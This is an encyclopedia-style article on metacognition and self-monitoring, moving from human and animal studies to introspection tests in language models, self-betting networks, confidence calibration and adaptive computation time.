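# Metacognition and self-monitoring in artificial neural networks

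## What metacognition is, and how a language model works

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A student does both when she notices that she hasn't understood a page and rereads it. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people for about half a century and in other animals since the 1990s. Researchers now look for it in artificial neural networks, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

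Suppose a user asks a language model for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century organ builder. The model replies "I don't know", and its training did leave the fact out. At least two processes could produce this reply, and the reply alone doesn't show which one did. The first is a form of self-knowledge, in which some process inside the model checks for the fact, fails to find it and reports the gap. The second is a much simpler rule that outputs "I don't know" when a name is rare. The rule would usually be right, because models usually lack facts about rare names, but it uses no information about the model's own state.

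The developmental psychologist John Flavell outlined the subject in a 1979 article. He defined metacognition broadly, and included both what people know about thinking in general, such as that long lists are hard to memorise, and what they experience during a task, such as the sense of having lost track. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described metacognition as a mechanism with two levels: an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending commands to start, continue or stop an action. For example, a student learning vocabulary judges how well she has mastered a word, and keeps studying if that falls short of the mastery she thinks the exam will require.

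Either flow can exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A network could similarly carry a signal that its answer is wrong and output the answer anyway. The loop can also run on inaccurate information. In one experiment they report, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it with 100% accuracy, but then recalled 49% of the items.

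Researchers who study language models use the word "metacognition" without agreeing on what it means. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that some authors use it for a model's evaluation of its own competence from its internal representations, while others use it for little more than revising a draft answer. The survey also finds that studies reach opposite conclusions about whether models have metacognition, and some of that disagreement is probably about the word's meaning. Revision by itself is weak evidence of monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense, because a different model could revise the same draft.

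Three abilities are worth distinguishing. The first is monitoring and controlling one's own computation while it runs. The second is knowing the limits of one's knowledge, which a system could do partly from general facts about itself, just as a chemist can tell without searching her memory that she cannot list the kings of Assyria. The third is representing what others believe, want or know, which psychologists call theory of mind.

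Psychologists study theory of mind with the others partly because "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" and "I think the keys are in the drawer" both describe a belief rather than the keys. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued for a stronger connection in 2011. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarises his view as the claim that people learn about their own states by the same inference they use on other people. If he is right, a failure at either self-knowledge or theory of mind should predict trouble with the other. Rival accounts propose a separate mechanism for monitoring one's own mind, in which case a system could have either ability alone.

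### What people and monkeys taught

Much of the caution in this field goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the target answer. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had chosen Tide, students said that the brand was famous or that they liked the box.

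Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour do not observe the process behind it. They apply a theory of what usually causes such behaviour, and they are right when the theory happens to be right. A plausible account with no basis in the actual process is usually called confabulation. Another experiment supports this conclusion better than the stocking experiment does. Students read a passage from a John Updike novel, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students whose passage lacked the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so having read it in the passage gave the others no advantage in judging its influence. However, Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected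 people to be wrong, and all of these studies concern the causes of a judgment, not whether people can tell that they know a fact.

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, examined how people predict whether they will remember what they have just studied. On the direct-access view, people detect the strength of the memory trace itself, so their predictions are automatically accurate. Koriat defended a cue-utilization view, on which people infer their future recall from cues that generally go with it. These cues may come from the material (a pair of related words looks easy), from the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions, or from internal experience, such as how easily an item comes to mind or how familiar it seems. The prediction is then only as good as the correlation between cue and recall. Koriat cites an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan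 that deliberately broke this correlation. Participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They predicted better recall for the related pairs, but later remembered the unrelated pairs better.

The closest human evidence for the case of the organ builder's unfamiliar name concerns the feeling of knowing, the sense that one has an answer that won't come to mind. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe made some cue words familiar by having people rate them for pleasantness beforehand. This raised the feeling of knowing but didn't improve recall. Having participants generate the answers instead of reading them improved recall without changing the feeling of knowing. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*,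 likewise concluded that an early feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the terms of the question, not from early, partial retrieval of the answer. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity affects the feeling first and that, if the cue is familiar enough, the information that comes to mind affects it later.

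So a person might well give up on the question about the organ builder because the name is unfamiliar, before trying to recall the year. This complicates the distinction between inspecting one's own state and using a surface cue. A feeling of familiarity is a state of the person, but it concerns the question rather than the answer, and an outsider who knew which names are common could predict it fairly well. Koriat notes that one participant's predictions forecast another participant's memory moderately well, presumably because the same items are hard for everyone.

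Such cues can also mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* points out that ease of processing often goes with a correct answer, but that in hurried reasoning the fluency of people's own responses gives them an illusion of being right. Nelson and Narens thought self-reports were still useful despite such distortions. They compared introspection to a telescope, which an early astronomer simply trusted but a student of optics examines to find out where it distorts. Even inaccurate monitoring can matter, because a system may use it to control its own behavior.

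Animals can't report on their own mental states, so experimenters have to infer self-assessment from behaviour. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, separates public mechanisms, which use information open to any observer, from private ones, which use the subject's privileged access to its own state. The first animal in this literature, a dolphin, had to tell a tone of 2100 hertz from lower ones, and could press a third paddle to escape to an easy trial. It escaped mostly when the tone was close to 2100 hertz. But difficulty depended on pitch, so the dolphin may simply have learned that tones in a certain range seldom earned a reward. The rule about rare names likewise relies on an observable feature that correlates with difficulty.

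Hampton's own 2001 experiment was harder to explain without metacognition. Rhesus monkeys saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out in a memory test. Before the test images appeared, a monkey could accept the test and win a preferred reward if correct, or decline it for a guaranteed but less attractive one. On other trials it had to take the test. Monkeys were more accurate on tests they accepted than on tests they were forced to take. They declined more often after longer delays, and overwhelmingly declined when Hampton had shown no image at the start. The images changed every day, so the monkeys could not have learned which ones to avoid, and because they chose before the test, they could not go by their own hesitation over it. Hampton still concluded only tentatively that the monkeys were introspecting, because he had reasoned by elimination and his list of alternatives was incomplete.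 The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* covers later studies that found the same tendency to decline after long delays or when no image had been shown.

A first-order representation is about the task or the world, and a second-order one is about a first-order representation. Even a private signal may be only first-order. In a 2008 paper, Carruthers explained the animal results in first-order terms. A similar explanation for Hampton's monkeys might be that when a monkey's memory has faded, it feels only a weak pull towards the test and chooses the sure reward instead. The strength of the memory would then determine the choice without the monkey representing the memory as weak. According to Singh and colleagues, progress in this debate required neural as well as behavioural evidence.

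They draw the same distinction for machines. A language model that labels a text as positive or negative computes the label from its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. Every output of a network depends on its internal states, so this dependence alone isn't enough for self-monitoring. They contrast it with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Researchers disagree about what would show that a network can do this, and about whether introspection requires it.

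### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Almost all current models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a late layer can in principle use what an early layer added.

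A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs, unlike its weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. An experimenter can record every activation and change any of them during a run, which is far more than Hampton could do with his monkeys.

After the last layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by giving token i the value exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If training covered the organ builder's birth year many times, most of the probability is likely to fall on one year; if not, it may spread over many. The spread gives some indication of whether the answer will be right. By itself, though, the distribution over possible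 next words is a first-order quantity, and its spread also depends on how many ways there are to phrase the same fact.

This design limits where a loop of monitoring and control could run. While the model computes one token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. This is true of attention too, because a layer reads from earlier positions only what the layers beneath it wrote there. A signal in a middle layer that a fact is missing can therefore affect the layers above it immediately, but a late layer can affect the early ones only through the token that the program picks, which is then fed into the first layer.

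Written reasoning widens that route. Many recent models write out long working before the answer, where they may restate the problem, check a step or abandon an approach. Each written token becomes input for everything that follows, so a written assessment such as "this date looks wrong" can alter later computation at every layer. The Nisbett and Wilson worry applies here too, since the text may give a plausible but inaccurate account of the model's computation. Some control also lies outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls tools. If the harness sends every answer back for a second look, its code, rather than the network, starts the check.

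Developers make a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Because people often write about doubting, misremembering and not knowing, a base model can produce convincing sentences about inner states by imitation alone. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually with example conversations and rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. This stage shapes what the model outputs about itself and can teach it to decline certain kinds of question. An assistant may therefore output "I don't know" mostly because it was trained to respond that way to questions of a certain form, and not because of a check for the fact or the rarity of the name. Testing both the base model and the assistant is one way to find out how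 much post-training contributed.

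## What would count as self-monitoring in a network

Suppose an experimenter asks a language model what it is thinking about and, while the model computes its reply, adds a vector to its activations that makes the word "love" more likely. The model outputs "I am thinking about love". This reply matches the network's internal state and depends on it, since a vector for "bread" would have produced a different reply. But the question invites a reply that begins "I am thinking about", and after those words the network only had to output whatever word its activations made most likely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) uses this case to argue that a model can describe its own state correctly without recognising it. Researchers have proposed several standards for introspection in language models, and they disagree about whether this reply counts.

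### Four standards

The most permissive standard comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They applied this definition to replies from Google's Gemini models. One model wrote a poem about elephants, and its description of its creative process included having "read the poem aloud several times". This report fails the definition because the model could not have read the poem aloud and was probably imitating what human writers say about their work.

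Their other case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and makes odd words more likely. The network has no direct access to the setting, but it can reread its own text and judge how odd it is. In one example, Gemini correctly inferred a low temperature from its consistent, unadventurous replies. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. "I am thinking about love" also qualifies, because it is a roughly accurate description of the state that caused it.

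Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can accurately report that she has a fever, and her body's state caused the report, but she hasn't introspected. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. A model that infers its sampling temperature from its text fails this test, since anyone can read the text. The inference also worked badly in their experiments, where four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it had asked for a "factual" sentence.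 The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You can notice your own hunger without observing your behaviour, while other people have to rely on your expression, your words or physiological measurements. An experimenter can record every activation in a network, so none of its states is strictly private, but the network might still be able to access them with less computation than the experimenter needs.

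Whether the love sentence meets this standard depends on what the third party may do. A third party who saw only the question could not guess "love", but one who could also prompt the altered model might ask it for any word at all, get "love", and reach the same conclusion just as easily. Song and colleagues let the third party prompt the model, so the sentence probably fails the standard.

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it isn't grounded if the model simply learned the sentence in training. The state's influence on the description must also be internal, so it can't run through text the model has already produced, which excludes the temperature case. The fourth criterion is that the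 description must come from a metacognitive representation. The network has to register something like "a thought about love" before or while it replies, and not merely turn an impulse to say "love" into the word. The love sentence meets only the first three criteria.

Lindsey has no direct test for metacognitive representation and looks for indirect evidence by changing the question to whether the model notices any unexpected thought. The added vector pushes the output towards "love", not towards "yes". Lindsey therefore argues that a model that answers "yes" with the vector and "no" without it must have represented the intrusion in some way, even if only as something unusual.

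Singh and colleagues think this conclusion goes too far. They require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input provides, and second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of a first-order representation. The love sentence and the "yes" both meet the first condition, because the experimenter changed the activations but not the prompt. Neither establishes the second. To use their comparison with reflective programs, the network may have used "love" as any program uses a value in its memory, without obtaining a description of it.

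They illustrate the gap with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm (length) of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If the original vector h and the added vector v are at right angles, as two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions roughly are, the new length is √(‖h‖² + ‖v‖²). With lengths of 100 and 75, the new length is 125, which exceeds a threshold of 110. The rule would report the alteration correctly, and for the right causal reason, without monitoring the state as such. It would also misfire on any unaltered prompt that produced a long enough vector.

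Lindsey might reply that the detector's signal is already a crude metacognitive representation, since he accepts recognition that captures only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues answer this kind of point with an argument from the philosopher William Ramsey, who held that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay does not. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, but saying that it represents the temperature explains little more unless the system uses the strip as a stand-in for the temperature.

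They admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, but they describe what stronger evidence would look like. A signal that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processes should use it, for example to hedge an answer. Experimenters should also be able to separate the supposed content from the cue, for instance by producing long vectors without an intervention and interventions without long vectors.

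Evidence of use is probably the most important of these for metacognition, because metacognition includes control. Under a definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, which Comșa and Shanahan quote, an introspecting system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it goes. The love sentence is not enough to meet this definition, but it would help if the model could also set the intruding word aside when answering an unrelated question.

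### Inner sense, inference and transparency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists six conditions that a process might have to meet to count as introspection, of which only three are widely accepted. One disputed condition is detection, which requires an introspective judgment to respond to a state that already existed. The encyclopedia's example is a person who says in inner speech that she is saying a certain phrase to herself, without knowing beforehand what the phrase will be. Her statement is true, but she hasn't detected anything. The love sentence is similar because the network may detect nothing until the last word, but in that case the concept was already active.

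On some views, people know their own states through further states about those states. David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain" whose product is distinct from the state it scans. David Rosenthal replaces the scan with a higher-order thought, roughly a belief about the first-order state. Some philosophers also tie consciousness to such higher-order states, but a test for self-monitoring doesn't have to settle whether they are right. Both accounts require a second state, and the love sentence is not evidence of one.

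Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple monitor that works much like the love case. Their mechanism copies a belief, attaches "I believe that" to the front and stores the result as a new belief. The model likewise attached "I am thinking about" to "love", but it took those opening words from the question. If the experimenter had asked what it was afraid of, the same vector might well have produced "I am afraid of love". Alvin Goldman similarly objected that Nichols and Stich don't explain how their mechanism distinguishes a belief from a desire. A good test would therefore check whether a model correctly reports the kind of state as well as its content.

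Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, denies that people have such a monitor for attitudes such as belief. He argues that people interpret their own attitudes quickly and unconsciously, although he accepts that they can introspect perceptions and mental images. A model that writes a page about love, rereads it and outputs "I seem to be thinking about love" has done roughly what Carruthers thinks people do. Comșa and Shanahan, who place their definition in this inferential tradition, could call this introspection, but it fails Lindsey's internality criterion. If Carruthers is right, the stricter standards require networks to have an ability that people lack for their own beliefs. Singh and colleagues accept that self-knowledge by inference is easier to achieve, but they dispute the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states.

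Alex Byrne defends a transparency account, on which people learn what they believe by considering the world. In Gareth Evans's example, a person answers the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" by thinking about world affairs, not about her own mind. Byrne states this as a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. A language model could follow something like this rule by working out that Paris is the capital of France and then adding "I believe" in front. Its reports of belief would usually be right, and it wouldn't need a monitor. But the rule yields nothing when a model can't settle whether P is true, so the model would need some further process to report that it doesn't know an organ builder's birth year. Thinking about the world also couldn't reveal that someone had altered the model's activations.

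People may well use all of these methods. If networks do too, evidence about how a model reports its beliefs may be little help in understanding how it reports its confidence or notices an error. Similarly, Lindsey's simplest explanation of his own results is that several narrow circuits each support one kind of report.

### The architectural argument

Auguste Comte objected in 1830 that a thinker cannot split in two, with one part reasoning while the other watches, because the organ observing and the organ observed are the same. Some people now make a similar argument against self-monitoring in language models, saying that a single pass through the layers only runs forward, so the model cannot observe itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William James conceded Comte's point about simultaneous observation but thought that people could observe a mental process immediately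 after it happened. A transformer could do something similar, because its later layers can use the output of its earlier layers.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, defend a stronger form of the architectural argument. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation, and they construct a program that does this by generating its own source code and running it on a virtual machine inside itself. To do the same, a bare language model would need an adequate description of its own weights and of the mechanisms that run them. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, and list incomplete self-access, feedforward processing and limited depth as possible causes. Depth matters because a network of 80 layers performs 80 steps in sequence for each token, and if it simulated all 80 one by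 one, it would have no steps left to evaluate the result.

This is a serious obstacle to complete self-simulation, which Zhang and colleagues want because they study systems that redesign themselves. Monitoring requires much less. A smoke alarm can detect smoke without simulating the kitchen, and people can notice that they have lost track of an argument without having a description of their own synapses.

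Attention gives later positions access to stored results from earlier ones, so a weaker version of the argument, that only the text passes from one token's computation to the next, is false. *Latent Introspection* (2026) demonstrates that these stored results can affect self-reports. The experimenters added a concept vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it and asked whether a concept had been injected. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.8% to about 39.9%. Because the wording of both turns was fixed, the difference must have come from the stored results. This doesn't show that the network represented those results as its own states, so it doesn't establish whether Singh and colleagues' second condition is met.

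The route still runs only upwards through the layers, so only some of the operations that run after a transformer computes a value can use it (see *information flow in transformers*). This restriction applies to the standard transformer, not to neural networks in general. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposed a design that removes it by giving every layer access to all earlier hidden representations. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) classifies a range of recurrent designs, including some in which a deep layer influences a shallow one.

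Even in the standard design, a model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, such as a note that a date looks wrong. Lindsey's internality criterion excludes what a model learns about itself this way, and an outsider can read the same words just as easily. Written self-assessment may still work well as a means of control.

### What training could reward

An architecture that permits self-monitoring doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Next-word prediction never directly rewards a model for describing its own activations correctly, but it could reward some monitoring indirectly. The training signal from a later word passes back through attention to the computations at earlier positions, so a network can learn to store information there that will be useful later. Lindsey suggests that tracking whether recent words were likely helps a model, and that one way to do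 this is to consult its own stored predictions. Post-training may add another reason for monitoring, because users can write words into an assistant's reply to manipulate it, and a model that compares those words with what it was about to output could detect the manipulation.

These are conjectures. Lindsey notes that models never encounter injected concepts in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that introspective abilities emerge from standard training without explicit supervision, but it defines introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy (roughly, how the model responds to inputs). Lindsey would call a model's knowledge of how it would respond "self-modeling" and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

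The most obvious way to encourage self-monitoring is to reward a model for declining questions that it would get wrong. But the model could earn much of that reward by simply declining questions about rare names. Training favours a better method only where this rule fails, such as when the model happens to have learned an obscure organ builder's birth year or lacks a particular fact about a celebrity. If training includes few such cases, the model may learn only the rule.

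Developers could also train self-reports directly. Singh and colleagues exclude models trained this way from their experiments, because the training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. Early psychologists took nearly the opposite view of people. Wilhelm Wundt reportedly disregarded introspective reports from anyone with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. Training doesn't make a monitor any less real, but if a model was trained to report one kind of state, researchers have to test it on other kinds before they can call the ability general.

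## Networks designed to monitor themselves

Engineers can build a monitor into a network and train it directly, rather than relying on ordinary training to produce one. We can learn little from these networks about what goes on inside a language model, but they show that a network can assess its own answers and what trade-offs this involves. Because the designers know exactly what the monitor takes as input, its signal is easier to interpret than a chatbot's "I don't know".

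### A second network that bets on the first

Some people with damage to the visual cortex can locate a stimulus in the blind part of their visual field while reporting that they saw nothing. People with this condition, called blindsight, can do a task without knowing that they can. Persaud and colleagues tested whether a patient, GY, knew when he was right by having him bet high or low on each answer. GY located faint stimuli correctly on 74% of trials but seldom bet high.

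Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, modelled this with pairs of networks. The first-order network learned to reproduce an input pattern at its output, and its most active output unit counted as its answer about where the stimulus was. A comparator subtracted each output from the matching input, which turned the first network's errors into a pattern of activity. Pasquali and colleagues trained the second-order network to use a weighted sum of these differences to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong. They then tested 15 trained pairs on familiar patterns and on noisier versions that stood in for GY's faint stimuli.

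The noise barely changed accuracy, which went from 80% to 78.5%. But the share of advantageous bets (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one) fell from 66% to 48.5%. Pasquali and colleagues consider this a close match to GY, whose share fell from 80% to 32%. However, this measure mixes how well the bets separate right answers from wrong ones with how willing the bettor is to bet high at all. Percentages calculated from their results separate the two:

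| | Correct answers | High bets after a correct answer | High bets after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, familiar patterns | 80% | 63% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 37% | 9% |

With faint stimuli, GY was no longer more likely to bet high when he was right. The networks still were under noise, and about 94% of their high bets followed a correct answer. Noise mostly made them more cautious, probably because it enlarged the differences that the comparator computed. So the simulation reproduces the fall in advantageous bets, but not GY's loss of metacognitive sensitivity (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). The networks were also too cautious on familiar patterns, where always betting high would have been advantageous on 80% of trials.

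In another simulation, Pasquali and colleagues trained the second network on random patterns, froze it, reset the first network and trained that one to recognise letter strings from an artificial grammar. After brief training, the first network was right on 72% of strings. The frozen network bet high after 51% of the first network's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the second network had done more than memorise which patterns called for a high bet, and that an ability to judge errors can carry over to new material. Liu and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the unsettled questions about language models.

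The comparator has a better claim to meeting the second-order standard of Singh and colleagues than a threshold on the length of an activation vector does. Its activity is about how well the first network has represented its input, which Pasquali and colleagues stress is different from the strength of that network's signal. But an outsider who saw the inputs and the graded outputs could do the same subtraction, so the comparator has hardly any privileged access. In a third simulation, of a card-gambling task, the second network has more privileged access because it receives the activity of the first network's hidden units, which an outsider with only the inputs and outputs can't see. However, Pasquali and colleagues deny that this second network represents accuracy, because the two networks' representations are causally dependent.

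The comparator also relies on an unusual task, in which the network must reproduce its input, so the difference between input and output is the error. A language model asked for an organ builder's birth year has no copy of the correct answer to compare with its own. The bets control nothing in these simulations. Pasquali and colleagues assume that such signals could guide first-order processing, but they did not test this.

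### Does the monitor help with the task?

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents that act on a seven-by-seven grid. A "self-model" module receives the agent's memory state, a shared workspace and the action the agent is about to take, and passes a compressed summary to the part that outputs confidence. When the self-model was removed, task performance stayed largely intact, but the sensitivity of the confidence signal fell to chance level. Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight. The result is weak because the confidence output had no other source of information. Pasquali and colleagues had avoided cutting this link in their own networks because doing so "would obviously result in a dissociation".

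Phua's noise experiment is more informative. Agents with only a workspace were fragile when Phua added noise to it, while agents that also had a self-model were robust. But the agents with a self-model stayed robust when Phua switched it off, so the self-model's monitoring can't fully explain their robustness.

Vargas, Kastel, Pasquali, Cleeremans and colleagues tested whether a betting network improves performance on the main task. Their paper on the design, called MAPS, appears in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). MAPS adds to the paired networks a "cascade" that lets activation build up gradually over 50 steps. A longer manuscript, *MAPS* (2025), reports that the second network raised betting accuracy from 50% to 86% in a version of the blindsight task. Accuracy on the main task rose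 only from 95% to 96%, not a significant change, while the cascade without a second network reached 97%.

Results on video games were more mixed. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the plain agent scored 1.21 on average. Adding a second network gave 0.97, adding a cascade gave 0.76, and adding both gave 6.15. That last gain is large, but each version was trained only three times. In the road-crossing game Freeway, the full design scored 21.6 and the plain agent 24.6, a difference well within the noise. The second network in these games learned to bet high when the latest reward beat a running average, so its bets tracked how the game was going rather than whether a particular move was right. The bet apparently doesn't influence the choice of moves. If so, any benefit came from the way the extra objective shaped training, which isn't control in Nelson and Narens's sense. Training was also slow,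 with each run taking roughly six days per million game steps.

*MetaCOG* (2021) learns how reliable an object detector is and uses this to correct the detector's output. In a test with 40,000 simulated faulty detectors, its accuracy rose quickly over the first 40 scenes. The monitor is a separate probabilistic model, though, so this is closer to one system learning another's error patterns than to a network monitoring itself.

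A betting network also needs feedback on whether the first network was right in order to learn. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) proposes two substitutes for when such feedback is scarce. If the errors come from random noise inside the network, averaging its representations over time gives an estimate of the truth. Alternatively, the second network could try to predict the next first-order representation and lower its confidence when the prediction fails. This second method can lower confidence mistakenly, because a surprising event may still be perceived correctly.

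### Rescaled confidence and disagreement

Most engineers had a more practical aim. They wanted a confidence figure good enough to determine when a car should rely on other sensors or a hospital should call a doctor. An image classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities, just as a language model does for tokens. The highest probability serves as its confidence. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence, for example.

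Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large classifiers of the time were overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network gets nearly all its training pictures right, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number T before converting the scores to probabilities, as a language model's sampling temperature does. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top category gets a probability of 87% when T is 1 and 67% when T is 2. Engineers choose the T that best fits labelled examples held back from training.

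Guo and colleagues measured the effect of temperature scaling by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories, this calibration error fell from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to correct confidence after training.

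Yet the method involves almost no self-monitoring. T is the same for every picture and reflects how overconfident the network was on past examples. It never changes the answer, and with only two categories it can't change how answers rank by confidence. It therefore improves calibration without necessarily improving sensitivity. Any control comes from outside the network, from the person or program that decides what to do with doubtful cases.

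A fixed correction also depends on new inputs resembling the old ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared this kind of correction with methods that use disagreement between predictions. One such method is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The program averages their predictions, so confidence drops when they disagree. Dropout, which switches off random units, is normally a training technique, but engineers can keep it on afterwards, run the same network many times and average the results. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) notes that this amounts to an ensemble whose members share their parameters.

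Guo and colleagues had brought the calibration error below 1 percentage point on undistorted pictures from a collection with ten categories. Ovadia and colleagues distorted pictures from the same collection in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. On a quarter of the distorted test sets, an ordinary network's calibration error was at least 28.8 points. The corresponding figure was 18.0 for temperature scaling, 17.4 for dropout and 11.0 for an ensemble of ten. On advertising data with scrambled features, temperature scaling was typically worse than no correction.

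Ensembles had the best overall record, and doubling the width of a single network did not produce the same benefit. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one network, but five networks gave most of the gain. Ensembles also failed on some unfamiliar inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA from known bacteria with DNA from bacteria absent from training, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

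Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is arguably a second-order signal, since it concerns their predictions rather than the picture alone. However, outside code compares the predictions, and no member of the ensemble has access to the comparison. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the members share. If every network has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, they may all give the same wrong label to a cow on a beach.

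### Learning when to stop

In adaptive computation time, which Graves introduced in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), the network itself controls how long it works on an input. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, so it can work on the same input for several rounds. After each round, a halting unit reads the current state and computes a score between 0 and 1. *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computational Time* (2018) writes this score as h = σ(Wu + b), where u is the state, W and b are learned, and σ maps any number into that range.

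The program adds up the scores and stops the network once the total reaches 1 minus a tiny margin, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, so the network stops after the third round. The output is a weighted average of the three rounds' outputs. The first two weights are the scores 0.2 and 0.5, and the third is the remainder, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

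Without a penalty on computation, such a network would compute for as long as possible to avoid errors. Training therefore minimises the prediction error plus τ(N + R), where N is the number of rounds, R is the remainder and τ sets how heavily computation is penalised. In the example the penalty is 3.3τ. N changes only in whole steps, so it gives training no useful gradient, but R shrinks smoothly as the earlier scores rise, and higher early scores eventually save a whole round. Graves had no principled way to choose τ unless computation and error can be measured in a common unit, such as money. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applied the same rule to image classifiers, with a score after each block of layers, so that a network can skip its later blocks.

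*PonderNet* (2021) redefined the score as the probability of stopping now, given that the network hasn't already stopped. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 give a 20% chance of stopping after the first round, 40% after the second (0.8 × 0.5) and 16% after the third (0.4 × 0.4), with 24% left for later rounds. Training also averages the errors of the separate answers instead of blending the answers first, so each round's answer has to be good by itself.

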